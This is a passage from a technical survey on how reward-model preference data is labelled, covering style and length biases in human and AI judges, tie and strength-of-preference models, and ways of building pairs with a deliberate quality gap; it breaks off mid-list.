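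A confident tone can mislead a judge by counting in an output's favour and by making its errors harder to notice, so that the gap in quality between the two outputs seems smaller. References can have the same effect. Bai and colleagues remarked that their crowdworkers often preferred outputs with links that didn't work, although clicking on the links would have shown this.

### The reader's opinions and the side of the screen

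People also seem to prefer outputs that agree with them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research in which matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of human preferences. This is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, since an output that agrees with a well-informed user is often right. Unlike length, agreement depends on who is judging. In a mixed group, the preferences of people with opposite opinions partly cancel out, but this doesn't help when the judge is the user who wrote the prompt, as on Arena.

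Position has no effect in some settings. On Compar:IA, the first of the two models won 49.94% of votes. But Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports a bias towards the left-hand output in votes from an experiment that began in March 2026. Arena turned 10% of ordinary chats into comparisons and counted only votes for one side. These users had come for an answer rather than to judge models, which may have made them less careful. Arena now estimates the bias and corrects for it.

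### Rankings adjusted for style

Public comparison sites use the cue model to adjust their rankings. LMSYS (2024), which ran Arena at the time, introduced "style control" in August 2024. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, explains the method. The usual regression gives each model a score. Style control adds terms for the differences in length, headers, bold text and lists between the two outputs, so that a model no longer gets credit for them. Length had by far the largest effect of these. After this adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

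In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and emotional tone to the adjustment. Length still had a coefficient of 0.24, while no measure of tone exceeded 0.05 in either direction. Claude 3.7 rose, while Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the Maverick version "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

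Scale AI's adjustment also accounts for loading time, because users tended to prefer the slower output. Its researchers suggest that people may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought. After all the adjustments, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first.

Rankings move much more on Compar:IA. On 27 July 2026, switching on its style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for formatting, length and wording together, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places, although the adjusted and unadjusted ratings still correlated at 0.93. Ranks can change this much because the ratings are so close together. They estimate that one standard deviation more bold text adds about 18 Elo points, while only about 15 points separated Arena's top ten in September 2026.

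It isn't clear that the adjusted rankings are more accurate. Zilinskas and colleagues compared them with scores on tests of ability that don't involve human votes. For the 38 models that also appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many such tests, the rank correlation was 0.72 before any adjustment, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. The formatting adjustment lowered the correlation on all seven tests, though each drop could be due to chance. Stronger models may organise their answers better, in which case the adjustment removes a real difference in quality. But the tests mostly cover subjects such as science, mathematics and programming, so they may be a poor measure of how well models answer everyday questions.

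Rankings adjusted for style have become standard. Arena's text ranking used style control by default in October 2026, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*. But Arena turned it off by default for its search ranking in August 2025, after noticing that style affected search votes differently.

### Do people rely on cues more when outputs are close?

In the table at the start of this section, the cue is worth 0.8 at every gap, and its effect is easier to see as the gap shrinks. Judges may instead rely more on the cue when they can't see a difference in substance, which would make $c$ itself grow. Style control subtracts the same amount for a given difference in style on every pair, so if $c$ does grow, the correction will be too small on the closest pairs.

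An experiment could write each output in a plain and an embellished style with the same content, then embellish the better output for half of the judges and the worse one for the other half. If $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the shares of judges who choose the better output in these two conditions, then

$$c = \frac{1}{2}\left[\log\frac{p_+}{1-p_+}-\log\frac{p_-}{1-p_-}\right]$$

With a constant cue of 0.8, these shares would be 98% and 90% at a gap of 3, and 73% and 35% at a gap of 0.2. Shares of 86% and 20% at a gap of 0.2 would mean that the cue had doubled to 1.6.

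The analysis would also have to allow for careless answers. If 10% of answers were random, a cue with a constant effect of 0.8 would appear to have an effect of 0.39 at a quality gap of 3 and 0.71 at a gap of 0.2. A researcher who ignored this would wrongly conclude that judges relied more on the cue when the outputs were closer in quality.

The clearest results across different quality gaps come from AI judges. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, added source labels and other signs of evidence to one output in each pair. When the content was otherwise the same, GPT-5.5 chose the output with the citations 85.8% of the time. When the plain output was slightly more specific, GPT-5.5 still chose the cited one 50.5% of the time. But when one answer was wrong, the AI judges they tested nearly always picked the right one. *PRIMEAPE* found that when people called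 a tie and an AI judge didn't, the AI judge picked the longer output 68.7% of the time. *AudioJudge* (2025) reports that a preference for longer spoken answers mainly affects pairs of similar quality. These results could occur whether a cue's influence stays constant or grows as the outputs become closer in quality.

For people, the evidence leans towards a constant cue:

- Yang and colleagues' reversal of length gives a cue of 0.39 for the closer pair of quality levels and 0.68 for the more distant pair, the opposite of what falling back would predict. But the samples are small, and the documents in the more distant pair probably differed more in length.
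- LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found the effects of style "fairly stable" over time. If people relied more on cues as models improved, these effects should have grown.
- On Compar:IA, one standard deviation more bold text raised the odds of winning by 20.3% among the lowest-rated models and 13.5% among the highest-rated. This compares levels of quality and not gaps, but it gives no sign that people depend more on formatting when both models are good.

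The judge's involvement may matter more than how close the outputs are. In the same data, bold text raised the odds by 15.8% when people voted after one exchange, but by only 3.1% when they had continued the conversation. The effect of varied vocabulary hardly changed. Zilinskas and colleagues warn that users decide whether to continue, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

Superficial cues therefore almost certainly determine a larger share of choices when two outputs are close in quality, but there is little evidence that people give the cues more weight in those choices. A direct test would repeat the reversal experiment with pairs that differ in quality by various amounts, while keeping the difference in length or formatting fixed.

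### When style is part of quality

Many readers would object to treating style as a distraction, because headings help people find one step in a long set of instructions, and a clear explanation is worth more than a muddled one with the same facts. Arena itself writes that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do".

The votes partly support this view, because people seem to reward formatting where it is useful. On Compar:IA, one standard deviation more code blocks raised the odds of winning by 13% on programming tasks and lowered them by 6% on writing tasks. Bold text showed no clear benefit in translations. Simply removing the influence of length can do harm. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work in which balancing the lengths of chosen and rejected outputs made a reward model less accurate overall and more than doubled its failures on prompts where people had preferred the longer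 output.

Arena is mainly concerned that style can hide errors. In July 2026 it added a ranking that weights factual accuracy at 25%, after automated agents checked more than two million claims from users' conversations. Models that people preferred were only slightly more likely to be accurate.

One way to decide whether a cue is superficial is to ask whether the judge would keep the choice after learning that the cue influenced it. Nobody would defend choosing an output because it was on the left side of the screen, but a cook who chose a recipe for its numbered steps would probably stand by that choice. The judge also needs to know what the cue indicates. Someone who chose an output for its links would probably change their mind on learning that none of them work, and a user who takes a slow response as a sign of careful thought might defend that preference until they learn that the server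 was busy.

People may defend a choice because they have already made it, so it would be better to warn a new group of judges before they choose. But warnings can be too strong. When Zhao and colleagues told AI judges increasingly firmly to ignore citations, the judges stopped favouring worse outputs that had citations, but they also began to call ties on pairs with a real difference. Two people had independently preferred the same output in 91 of 100 such pairs. Removing the citation formatting before the AI judge compared the outputs solved most of this problem. A study with people could similarly show the outputs first in the same plain format and then with their original formatting. Judges whose preference changed could say whether the formatting had been useful.

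The test works less well for flattery and agreement. A reader who learns that they chose an output because it agreed with them may reply that the output agreed because it was right, or that they enjoy being agreed with. A developer that wants accurate answers can't settle the matter by asking that reader.

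## Labels for ties and for strength of preference

A developer can avoid some of the arbitrary labels that judges give to close pairs by asking a different question or by using the answers differently. There are four common ways to handle a close pair:

- Force a choice, and train on it like any other.
- Discard the pair. Bai and colleagues did this with the weakest preferences and gave all the other comparisons equal weight.
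- Let the judge call a tie.
- Ask how much better the preferred output is. Touvron and colleagues combined this with a forced choice.

Discarding ties and weak preferences remained common after 2022. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) quotes the report on Meta's Llama 3 models, whose developers used DPO only on pairs labelled "better" or "significantly better". This removes the noisiest labels, but it wastes more paid labelling work as a model improves.

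### Two models of ties

The Bradley-Terry model leaves no room for ties. In 1967, P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper extended it by giving the judge a threshold. The judge perceives the score difference $d$ plus a random error, and calls a tie if the perceived difference is smaller than $\alpha$ in either direction. If the errors follow the logistic distribution, the judge prefers A with probability $\sigma(d-\alpha)$ and B with probability $\sigma(-d-\alpha)$. Writing $\theta$ for $e^{\alpha}$ gives

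$$P(\text{A preferred})=\frac{e^{d}}{e^{d}+\theta} \qquad\qquad P(\text{tie})=\frac{(\theta^2-1)\,e^{d}}{(e^{d}+\theta)(\theta e^{d}+1)}$$

Roger Davidson's model of 1970 starts from the odds. Among judges who do pick a winner, the odds of A over B should be $e^d$, as in the Bradley-Terry model, however many others call a tie. Davidson also made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two outputs' chances of winning. Together these requirements give

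$$P(\text{A preferred})=\frac{e^{d}}{e^{d}+1+\nu e^{d/2}} \qquad\qquad P(\text{tie})=\frac{\nu e^{d/2}}{e^{d}+1+\nu e^{d/2}}$$

This is the notation in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*. Chen and colleagues write $2\nu$ where it has $\nu$.

For two equal outputs, $d$ is 0 and the chance of a tie is $(\theta-1)/(\theta+1)$ in the Rao-Kupper model and $\nu/(\nu+2)$ in Davidson's. Setting $\theta=2$ and $\nu=1$ makes both one third. If A is better by 2, $e^d$ is 7.39. In the Rao-Kupper model, A then wins with probability 7.39/9.39 and B with probability 1/15.8, which leaves a 15% chance of a tie. In Davidson's model, the chance of a tie is 2.72/(7.39 + 1 + 2.72), or 24%.

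| Score difference | Rao-Kupper: A / tie / B | Davidson: A / tie / B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% / 33% / 33% | 33% / 33% / 33% |
| 0.5 | 45% / 32% / 23% | 42% / 33% / 25% |
| 2 | 79% / 15% / 6% | 67% / 24% / 9% |

The two models make nearly the same predictions for close pairs but differ more on clear ones. At a score difference of 4, the threshold model predicts 3% ties and Davidson's model predicts 12%. To find out which fits better, a developer could show the same pairs to two groups of judges and give only one group a tie button. At a score difference of 2, the better output should get 88% of the votes in the group without the button. In the other group, its share of the votes that aren't ties should be 93% if the threshold model is right and 88% if Davidson's is.

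### What forced choices do to the scores

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, proved that forcing a choice can make a reward model underestimate score differences. The argument has three steps:

1. Judges follow the Rao-Kupper model, and toss a coin when they would have called a tie. Output A's share of the choices is then its chance of winning plus half the chance of a tie.
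2. A Bradley-Terry reward model with enough data reproduces that share, so it learns a score difference $\hat d$ for which $\sigma(\hat d)$ equals the share.
3. Solving for $\hat d$ gives

$$\hat d = d+\log\frac{2\theta+(1+\theta^2)e^{-d}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta e^{-d}}$$

The added term always shrinks the estimate towards zero. With $\theta=2$, a true difference of 2 becomes 1.83, and the shrinkage never exceeds 0.22. The shrinkage can reach 0.96 with $\theta=5$, a value at which judges would call two thirds of equal pairs ties. Discarding the ties inflates the estimate in the Rao-Kupper model, where a difference of 2 becomes 2.52 with $\theta=2$, but leaves it at 2 in Davidson's model.

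The proof depends on the coin toss in step 1, which is doubtful. A judge with a threshold usually perceives a small difference even when they call a tie. If they follow that impression when forced to choose, their choices fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly and nothing shrinks. For a pair that differs by 0.5, they would then choose the better output in 54% of the would-be ties. Touvron and colleagues' results fit this slightly better than guessing, since their reward models predicted about 55% of people's choices on "negligibly better/unsure" pairs. But on those pairs, the reward models could have learned to predict a liking for longer outputs.

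### Training on tied pairs

Chen and colleagues built both tie models into DPO. For a pair with a winner, the loss is still the negative log probability of that win, so training pushes the two scores apart. For a tied pair, the loss is the negative log probability of a tie. This loss is smallest when the two outputs have equal scores, so training on ties pulls the scores together.

They tested this on two translation tasks and on summaries of Reddit posts. For translation, a model wrote 32 versions of each sentence and an automatic metric scored them. The best and worst versions formed a pair with a clear preference, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summaries, they first trained a model with ordinary DPO on all the data. For each post, they then treated the pair that this model separated least as the tie.

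Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring output labelled as the winner, made the policies worse on all three tasks. With the same pairs added, the two tie-aware versions performed about as well as DPO trained on clear pairs alone and stayed closer to the reference model. That makes sense because, in these versions, training on a tied pair keeps the relative probabilities of its two outputs close to those in the reference model.

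The table shows the average score difference that each policy gave to new translation pairs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Training | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on clear pairs | 8.2 (12.0) | 0.7 (13.2) |
| DPO on clear and tied pairs | 2.4 (3.3) | 0.4 (4.8) |
| Rao-Kupper version on both | 2.9 (4.3) | 0.0 (1.3) |
| Davidson version on both | 4.6 (5.8) | 0.0 (2.0) |

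The top row shows a hidden drawback of discarding close pairs. A policy trained only on clear pairs gave tied pairs an average difference near zero, but with a standard deviation of 13. It strongly favoured one output or the other in pairs that the metric scored almost equally. If a reward model behaves the same way, a policy trained against it will optimise for differences that no judge would recognise.

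The evidence from Liu and colleagues is weaker. They used two language models to identify equally good pairs in Anthropic's comparison data. Of more than 160,000 pairs, one model labeled 847 as ties and the other labeled 3,553. Because ties were so rare, the researchers trained on small subsets with varying shares of them. The tie-aware policy's advantage over ordinary DPO grew with the share of ties and was largest when every pair was a tie. But a tie-aware policy should barely change when trained only on ties. It starts out equal to the reference model, so the score difference of every pair is already zero, and so is the gradient of the tie loss. The result therefore mostly shows that leaving the model unchanged works better than training it on arbitrary labels.

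Both studies took their ties from automatic scores or AI models. Liu and colleagues say that datasets in which people could call ties were scarce and that new ones were expensive to collect. People's ties are probably noisier, because people also call ties when they are tired or don't know enough to judge.

### Ties in model rankings

People often vote for a tie on public comparison sites. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied three Arena datasets with about 160,000 votes in all, of which 30 to 40% were ties. Rating systems usually treat a tie as evidence that two models are equally good, and move their ratings closer together. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* describes a simple way to do this, counting each tie as half a win and half a loss, and notes that it can work well for estimating strengths.

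When Tang and colleagues ignored ties in updating the ratings, the ratings predicted later votes 0.5 to 3% better in relative terms, depending on the rating system, even though those later votes included ties. Leaving out an equal number of random votes gave no such benefit.

An AI model scored 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. People were 1.37 times as likely to call a tie on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings hardly mattered, except that ties were 4 to 11% less common in the tenth of votes with the widest gaps.

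Tang and colleagues conclude that ties mostly reflect the prompt. Two unequal models can both answer an easy question correctly, so a tie can be the right verdict on the outputs and still be weak evidence about the models. When a developer is comparing models, a high share of ties suggests that the prompts are too easy. Developers collecting training pairs can also use ties to find prompts that no longer challenge the model.

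### Using strength labels in training

Touvron and colleagues used their strength labels by subtracting a margin $m$ from the score difference in the reward model's loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c)-r_\phi(x,y_r)-m\big)$$

Suppose the chosen output already scores 2 above the rejected one. Without a margin, the loss is 0.13, and the reward model has little left to learn from the pair. With a margin of 3, the loss is 1.31, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. The researchers tried a set of small margins and a set of large ones. The small margins were 1 for "significantly better", 2/3 for "better", 1/3 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better/unsure". The large margins were 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the same labels. The table gives the helpfulness reward model's accuracy in 2023.

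| Judge's label | No margin | Small margin | Large margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better/unsure | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| Average | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The margins helped most on the pairs that were already easiest. On the closest pairs, the large margin did worse than the small one and slightly worse than no margin, though differences this small could be chance. Touvron and colleagues accepted this trade-off because they thought accuracy on distinct pairs mattered most for improving the policy. That judgement is harder to defend as distinct pairs become rarer.

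The margins also pushed reward scores towards two extremes, which the researchers warned could disrupt reinforcement learning. The loss helps to explain this, because it has the same form as the Rao-Kupper probability of a win, $\sigma(d-\alpha)$, but lacks the tie term that pulls the scores of close outputs together. Even when the label is "slightly better", the loss doesn't penalise a large difference in scores.

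*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes earlier methods of this kind as heuristic and proposes ordinal regression instead. Ordinal regression normally extends the Rao-Kupper idea to several thresholds. A perceived difference that falls between two neighbouring thresholds produces one label, and training maximizes the probability of the label that the judge gave. Training on a "slightly better" label therefore penalizes a large score difference as well as one in the wrong direction.

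*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) ran a matched comparison of ways to use strength labels. Three to five people judged each pair, rating one output "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other. They could also reject both outputs as invalid but could not call a tie. The researchers averaged the three most similar labels for each pair and discarded the 10% of pairs on which even those three differed widely. They then dropped pairs whose average rounded to zero (22% of the samples), which left about 7,100 pairs.

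They trained reward models on the same pairs with three losses. The first ignored strength of preference. The second subtracted a margin of 1, 2 or 3, depending on that strength. The third, a scaled loss, instead multiplied the ordinary loss by 1, 2 or 3, which is like showing the model a "much better" pair three times. The table gives the scores on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model ranks the better of two outputs higher. Its "Chat-Hard" section pairs good outputs with great ones.

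| Loss | Overall | Chat-Hard | Overall, starting from a ratings model | Chat-Hard, starting from a ratings model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No strength | 91.5 | 80.3 | 92.7 | 82.9 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 78.5 | 93.0 | 83.8 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 83.5 | 93.7 | 85.7 |

The ratings model had first been trained to predict people's helpfulness ratings of single outputs. Scaling gave the best result in every column, including on the closest pairs, while the margin gave no consistent benefit. One likely reason is that scaling doesn't require a set score difference. If a judge wrongly marks a pair "much better", the margin loss treats the pair as a likely win only when the preferred output scores at least 3 higher, while the scaled loss only gives the mistake more weight. Scaling is also a milder form of discarding, because a weak preference gets a third of the influence of a strong one.

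The advantage did not clearly carry over to the policies. When Wang and colleagues used the three losses for DPO, the policies scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on the Arena-Hard benchmark, with margins of error of about three points.

### How much a strength label can add

Strength labels would help little on close pairs even if judges always chose them honestly. Suppose again that a judge perceives the true score difference plus a logistic error. The table shows how much Fisher information one judgement gives about the true difference, depending on what the judge records. In this example, the strength labels are "slightly better" for a perceived difference of up to 1, "better" for up to 2.5 and "much better" for anything larger.

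| What the judge records | True difference of 0 | True difference of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A forced choice | 0.250 | 0.105 |
| A choice or a tie ($\theta=2$) | 0.296 | 0.170 |
| A choice and its strength | 0.320 | 0.299 |
| The exact perceived difference | 0.333 | 0.333 |

On a tied pair, a strength label adds 28% to the information in a forced choice, and even knowing the judge's exact strength of preference would add only a third. When the outputs differ by 2, the label nearly triples the information. It adds more on a clear pair because people can predict which output the judge will choose but not how strongly the judge will prefer it. On a close pair, both depend mostly on the judge's error. This fits the Llama 2 result that margins helped most where outputs were far apart.

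The same assumptions show how noisy a single label is.

| Label | True difference of 0.5 | True difference of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A much better | 12% | 38% |
| A better | 26% | 35% |
| A slightly better | 24% | 15% |
| B slightly better | 20% | 7% |
| B better | 13% | 4% |
| B much better | 5% | 1% |

On the close pair, one judge in six would call one output much better, and some of these judges would pick the worse output. Everyone who said "much better" would be sincere, but their judgment would contain an unusually large error. Real strength labels do carry some information. When people compared the same answers again after three days, they kept more of their "much better" choices than their "slightly better" ones. But a developer would do better to combine several people's labels.

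*ResponseRank*, which Kaufmann and colleagues published in December 2025, gives the most direct evidence for this. The method uses any sign of strength to sort comparisons from strongest to weakest, and trains a reward model to reproduce the order. For two comparisons with score differences $s_1$ and $s_2$, the first of which looks stronger, it maximizes

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1}\times\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}$$

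The 1 in each denominator represents a difference of zero, so the model also learns to score chosen outputs above rejected ones. With a single comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. Only the order matters, so nobody has to decide how many points "much better" is worth.

Kaufmann and colleagues tried three measures of preference strength on MultiPref, where four people had judged each pair, and tested the reward models on a newer version of RewardBench. Ranking pairs by how much the four people agreed raised accuracy by 3.0 percentage points over the ordinary loss, and matched the ordinary loss with about 30% fewer pairs. Ranking by the strength that judges stated raised accuracy by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant ($p=0.41$), and response time did not help.

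Self-reported strength did poorly here, but the comparison was uneven because agreement combined information from four people, while each stated strength came from one. MultiPref also offered only two levels, "slight" and "clear", and the method could use them only when the same judge had given both. A fairer test would average the four people's stated strengths. Wang and colleagues did average several labels per pair, which may be why strength helped them more. Their averages partly measure agreement, since a pair that people label "slightly better" in opposite directions ends up near zero.

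Measuring agreement is expensive because it takes several judges per pair, and the experiment does not show whether a developer with a fixed budget should collect four votes on one pair or one vote on each of four pairs. A judge who has already read both outputs can add a strength label at almost no extra cost, so the label is worth collecting even if it adds little information.

### What a tie can hide

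Judges may label two outputs a tie because they are equally good, because each is better in a different way, or because the judges missed a difference between them. The label doesn't show which reason applies. A developer could offer separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't tell", but this would help only when judges know they are unsure.

People also use the same scale differently. In the Rao-Kupper model, a judge with a threshold of $\theta=1.2$ calls 9% of equal pairs ties, while one with $\theta=4$ calls 60% ties, even if both perceive every pair equally well. Either fitting a separate threshold for each judge or comparing strengths only within one judge's labels, as *ResponseRank* did for stated strength, would correct for this.

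The most practical objection to tie labels is that they let judges avoid hard comparisons. Wang and colleagues left out the tie button to prevent this and to make judges look harder for small differences. As evidence that this works, they report that judges showed a consistent preference on 45.5% of the pairs whose two outputs had the same helpfulness rating. However, they combined labels by using the three most similar ones for each pair, and these can match by chance. If judges picked "slightly better" at random in either direction, the three labels would all match on 25% of pairs with three judges, 62.5% with four and every pair with five. So the 45.5% does not show that judges found real differences when forced to choose.

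A tie button does no harm if judges use it in moderation, but it hides real differences if they press it on most close pairs. In the Rao-Kupper model, a comparison of two nearly equal outputs gives $2p(1-p)^2$ of information about the difference between them, where $p$ is the chance that a judge picks a given output as the winner. This information is highest when judges call exactly a third of equal pairs ties, and it falls below the 0.25 of a forced choice only when they call more than 62% of them ties.

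In their September 2026 study of AI judges, Zhao and colleagues distinguished three meanings of a tie. A tie is correct when the outputs have the same content. It is calibrated when people can't separate the outputs either. It destroys resolution, the power to detect differences, when people do see a real gap. The study gave AI judges increasingly strict instructions to ignore citations, which made them call more ties. The instructions worked well on some of these pairs and badly on others.

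On pairs near the limit of what people could distinguish, at least one of two human annotators called a tie 96% of the time, and the AI judges called ties 96 to 100% of the time at the middle levels of strictness. The judges seemed well calibrated on these pairs, but the same instructions led to too many ties on pairs with a moderate gap, where people called only 9% ties. Told to put correctness first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the better output in 71.5% of judgements and called a tie in the rest. DeepSeek V4-Flash chose the better output in 79%. People had also tied only about one in eight of the pairs that Claude tied, and one in seven of those that DeepSeek tied, which is not much better than tying pairs at random. Under the strictest instructions, which demanded ties, GPT-5.5 chose the better output only 2% of the time.

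A test with obvious answers would not have revealed any of this, because the AI judges were still right at least 93% of the time on those. The overall share of ties would not have revealed it either, because a correct tie and one called out of laziness count the same. A developer who lets human or AI judges call ties needs some pairs that are known to be equal and some with a known moderate gap, to see which kind the judges are tying.

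Zhao and colleagues removed the citation formatting before the comparison, which brought the commercial AI judges back to 97 to 100% on the moderate pairs. This method costs five to six times as much as a single judgement. A model first has to rewrite each output as a plain record of its answer, its reasoning and any missing support. Much of the judging may already happen in this step, because the model has to identify what support is missing.

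## Choosing pairs with a deliberate quality gap

Tie and strength labels help a developer deal with close pairs that a judge has already read. The developer can also build pairs that are unlikely to be close. In many of these methods, nobody reads the pairs, because the developer infers the label from how each pair was made.

### Best against worst of several samples

The most common method samples $N$ outputs to a prompt, scores them with a reward model or an AI judge, and keeps the highest- and lowest-scoring outputs as the pair. If quality follows a bell curve, the expected gap between the two grows with $N$, but more and more slowly.

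Errors in the scores reduce the true quality gap between the chosen outputs. Suppose each score is the output's quality plus an independent error with the same variance as quality, so half the variance in the scores is noise. The scores then spread $\sqrt{2}$ times as widely as quality does, but on average only half of any difference between two scores reflects a difference in quality. The true gap is therefore $\sqrt{2}/2$, or about 71%, of what perfect scores would give.

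| Samples $N$ | Gap, perfect scores | True gap, half noise | Pairs in the wrong order, half noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13$s$ | 0.80$s$ | 25% |
| 4 | 2.06$s$ | 1.46$s$ | 11% |
| 8 | 2.85$s$ | 2.01$s$ | 4% |

A judge who is right on 75% of random pairs would be right on about 96% of these pairs at $N=8$ with perfect scores, and on about 87% with the noisy scores. Choosing pairs well can therefore avoid many of the repeated votes that closer pairs need.

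With 200 samples the expected gap would be about 5.5$s$, but such wide gaps don't seem to help. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, raised $N$ from 5 to 200 for four models, using a reward model's ranking as the label. Results on AlpacaEval 2.0 mostly stalled or fell. The researchers then trained policies on 21 combinations of positions in the score distribution. In most cases the best combination paired an output two standard deviations above the average with one equally far below it. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct this gave a length-corrected win rate of 48.2%, about three points more than the usual method. Pairing outputs one and two standard deviations above the average gave only 34.6%.

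The widest pairs produced the lowest training loss but not the best policies, which Xiao and colleagues interpret as a sign of overfitting. Perhaps the worst of 200 outputs often has an obvious flaw that the policy rarely repeats. Their method pairs the best of all the samples with the worst of only five. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for an output two standard deviations below the mean, but on a bell curve it would average only 1.16 below. Avoiding the most extreme output may therefore matter more than choosing one at an exact distance below the mean.

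### A stronger model against a weaker one

A developer can also take the chosen output from one model and the rejected output from a weaker one. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that a model can learn from the difference between the two outputs (the "delta") even when neither is better than what it already writes.

The first test used something easy to count, the number of sections with bold headings in an output. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 per output before training.

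| Training | Sections per output afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitate outputs with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| DPO, prefer 3 sections to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, prefer 2 sections to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both outputs with 3 sections | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate outputs with three sections lowered the number of sections it wrote, as expected. Training it to prefer three sections to two raised the number far beyond anything in the training data, until the model was turning nearly every word into a heading. This happened because the pairs favored more sections without indicating how many were enough.

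The main experiment started from the version of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, trained only by imitation. Tülu 3's developers had then collected outputs from many strong models and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to rate them. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but paired outputs from two small models of the same family, always labelling the larger model's output as chosen.

| Training pairs | Average on 11 benchmarks |
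|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 over 0.5 billion parameters | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 over 1 billion | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 over 1.5 billion | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 |

The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored only 57.5, but its outputs helped train a policy that scored 63.4. GPT-4o's labels matched the size-based labels on 80.5% of these pairs, and a policy trained on GPT-4o's labels scored 62.9.

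To test how the size of the gap affects training, Geng and colleagues trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the outputs from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Two pairings, which preferred the 72-billion-parameter model to the 32- or 14-billion one, made the policy worse than before training. Geng and colleagues suspect that both outputs in these pairs were much better than the policy's own, so DPO taught it to avoid good behaviour.

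### Why two weak teachers can help a stronger student

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression. Each model has a list of weights $\theta$ and answers yes to an input $x$ when $\theta\cdot x$ is positive, and no otherwise. A perfect model has weights $\theta^*$. The inputs follow a bell curve in every direction, so a model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its weights and $\theta^*$. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of that angle for the student, the stronger teacher and the weaker teacher. A higher cosine means higher accuracy.

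1. Training makes the stronger teacher's answer $y_c$ more probable and the weaker teacher's answer $y_r$ less probable, where yes is 1 and no is 0. The student's own prediction cancels, which leaves an update of $(y_c-y_r)\,x$. Inputs on which the teachers agree teach nothing.
2. Averaged over all inputs, each teacher's answers push along that teacher's own weights, scaled to length 1. The average update therefore points along $v=\theta_c/\|\theta_c\|-\theta_r/\|\theta_r\|$.
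3. The part of $v$ that points towards $\theta^*$ is $\alpha_c-\alpha_r$. This is positive whenever the first teacher is better, however weak both are.
4. The rest of $v$ consists of the teachers' errors, which may reinforce the student's. If $e$ is the overlap between these errors and the student's own, the student starts to improve when

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0\,e>0$$

If a student is right 80% of the time and its two teachers are right 70% and 60% of the time, the first term is 0.096. If the models' errors are unrelated and each model has 1,000 weights, the second term is typically about 0.02, so the student improves. With 10 weights, the second term would be about 0.2 and could easily make the student worse. Even with many weights, training has to stop before the teachers' errors build up.

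The assumption that errors are unrelated is the weak point in applying this to language models, because they learn from much of the same text and probably share many mistakes.

### Delta learning in Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes the method at a larger scale. For the reasoning models, the developers took chosen outputs from Qwen3 32B and rejected outputs from Qwen3 0.6B on 200,000 prompts, without using a judge to compare them. Training the model further to imitate the Qwen3 32B outputs had made it worse, but DPO on the pairs improved it.

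| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | Average on ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 70.1 |
| Imitation and DPO | 72.7 |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| All three | 74.1 |

These are single runs, but DPO helped both on its own and as preparation for reinforcement learning. The developers relied on model size partly because there were few open reasoning models to draw on for a varied pool. For models that answer without a long reasoning stage, they also used pairs ranked by an AI judge and found that the two kinds of data complemented each other.

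### A newer version against an older one

When a model trains on its own outputs, a developer can keep using an old version as the source of rejected outputs. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang and colleagues used this to counter the shrinking gap in self-rewarding training. Each round has five steps:

1. The current model and the initial model each write seven outputs to a prompt, and the current model scores all 14.
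2. The current model's best output becomes the chosen one. The lowest-scoring of the 14 becomes the rejected one.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a provisional next model.
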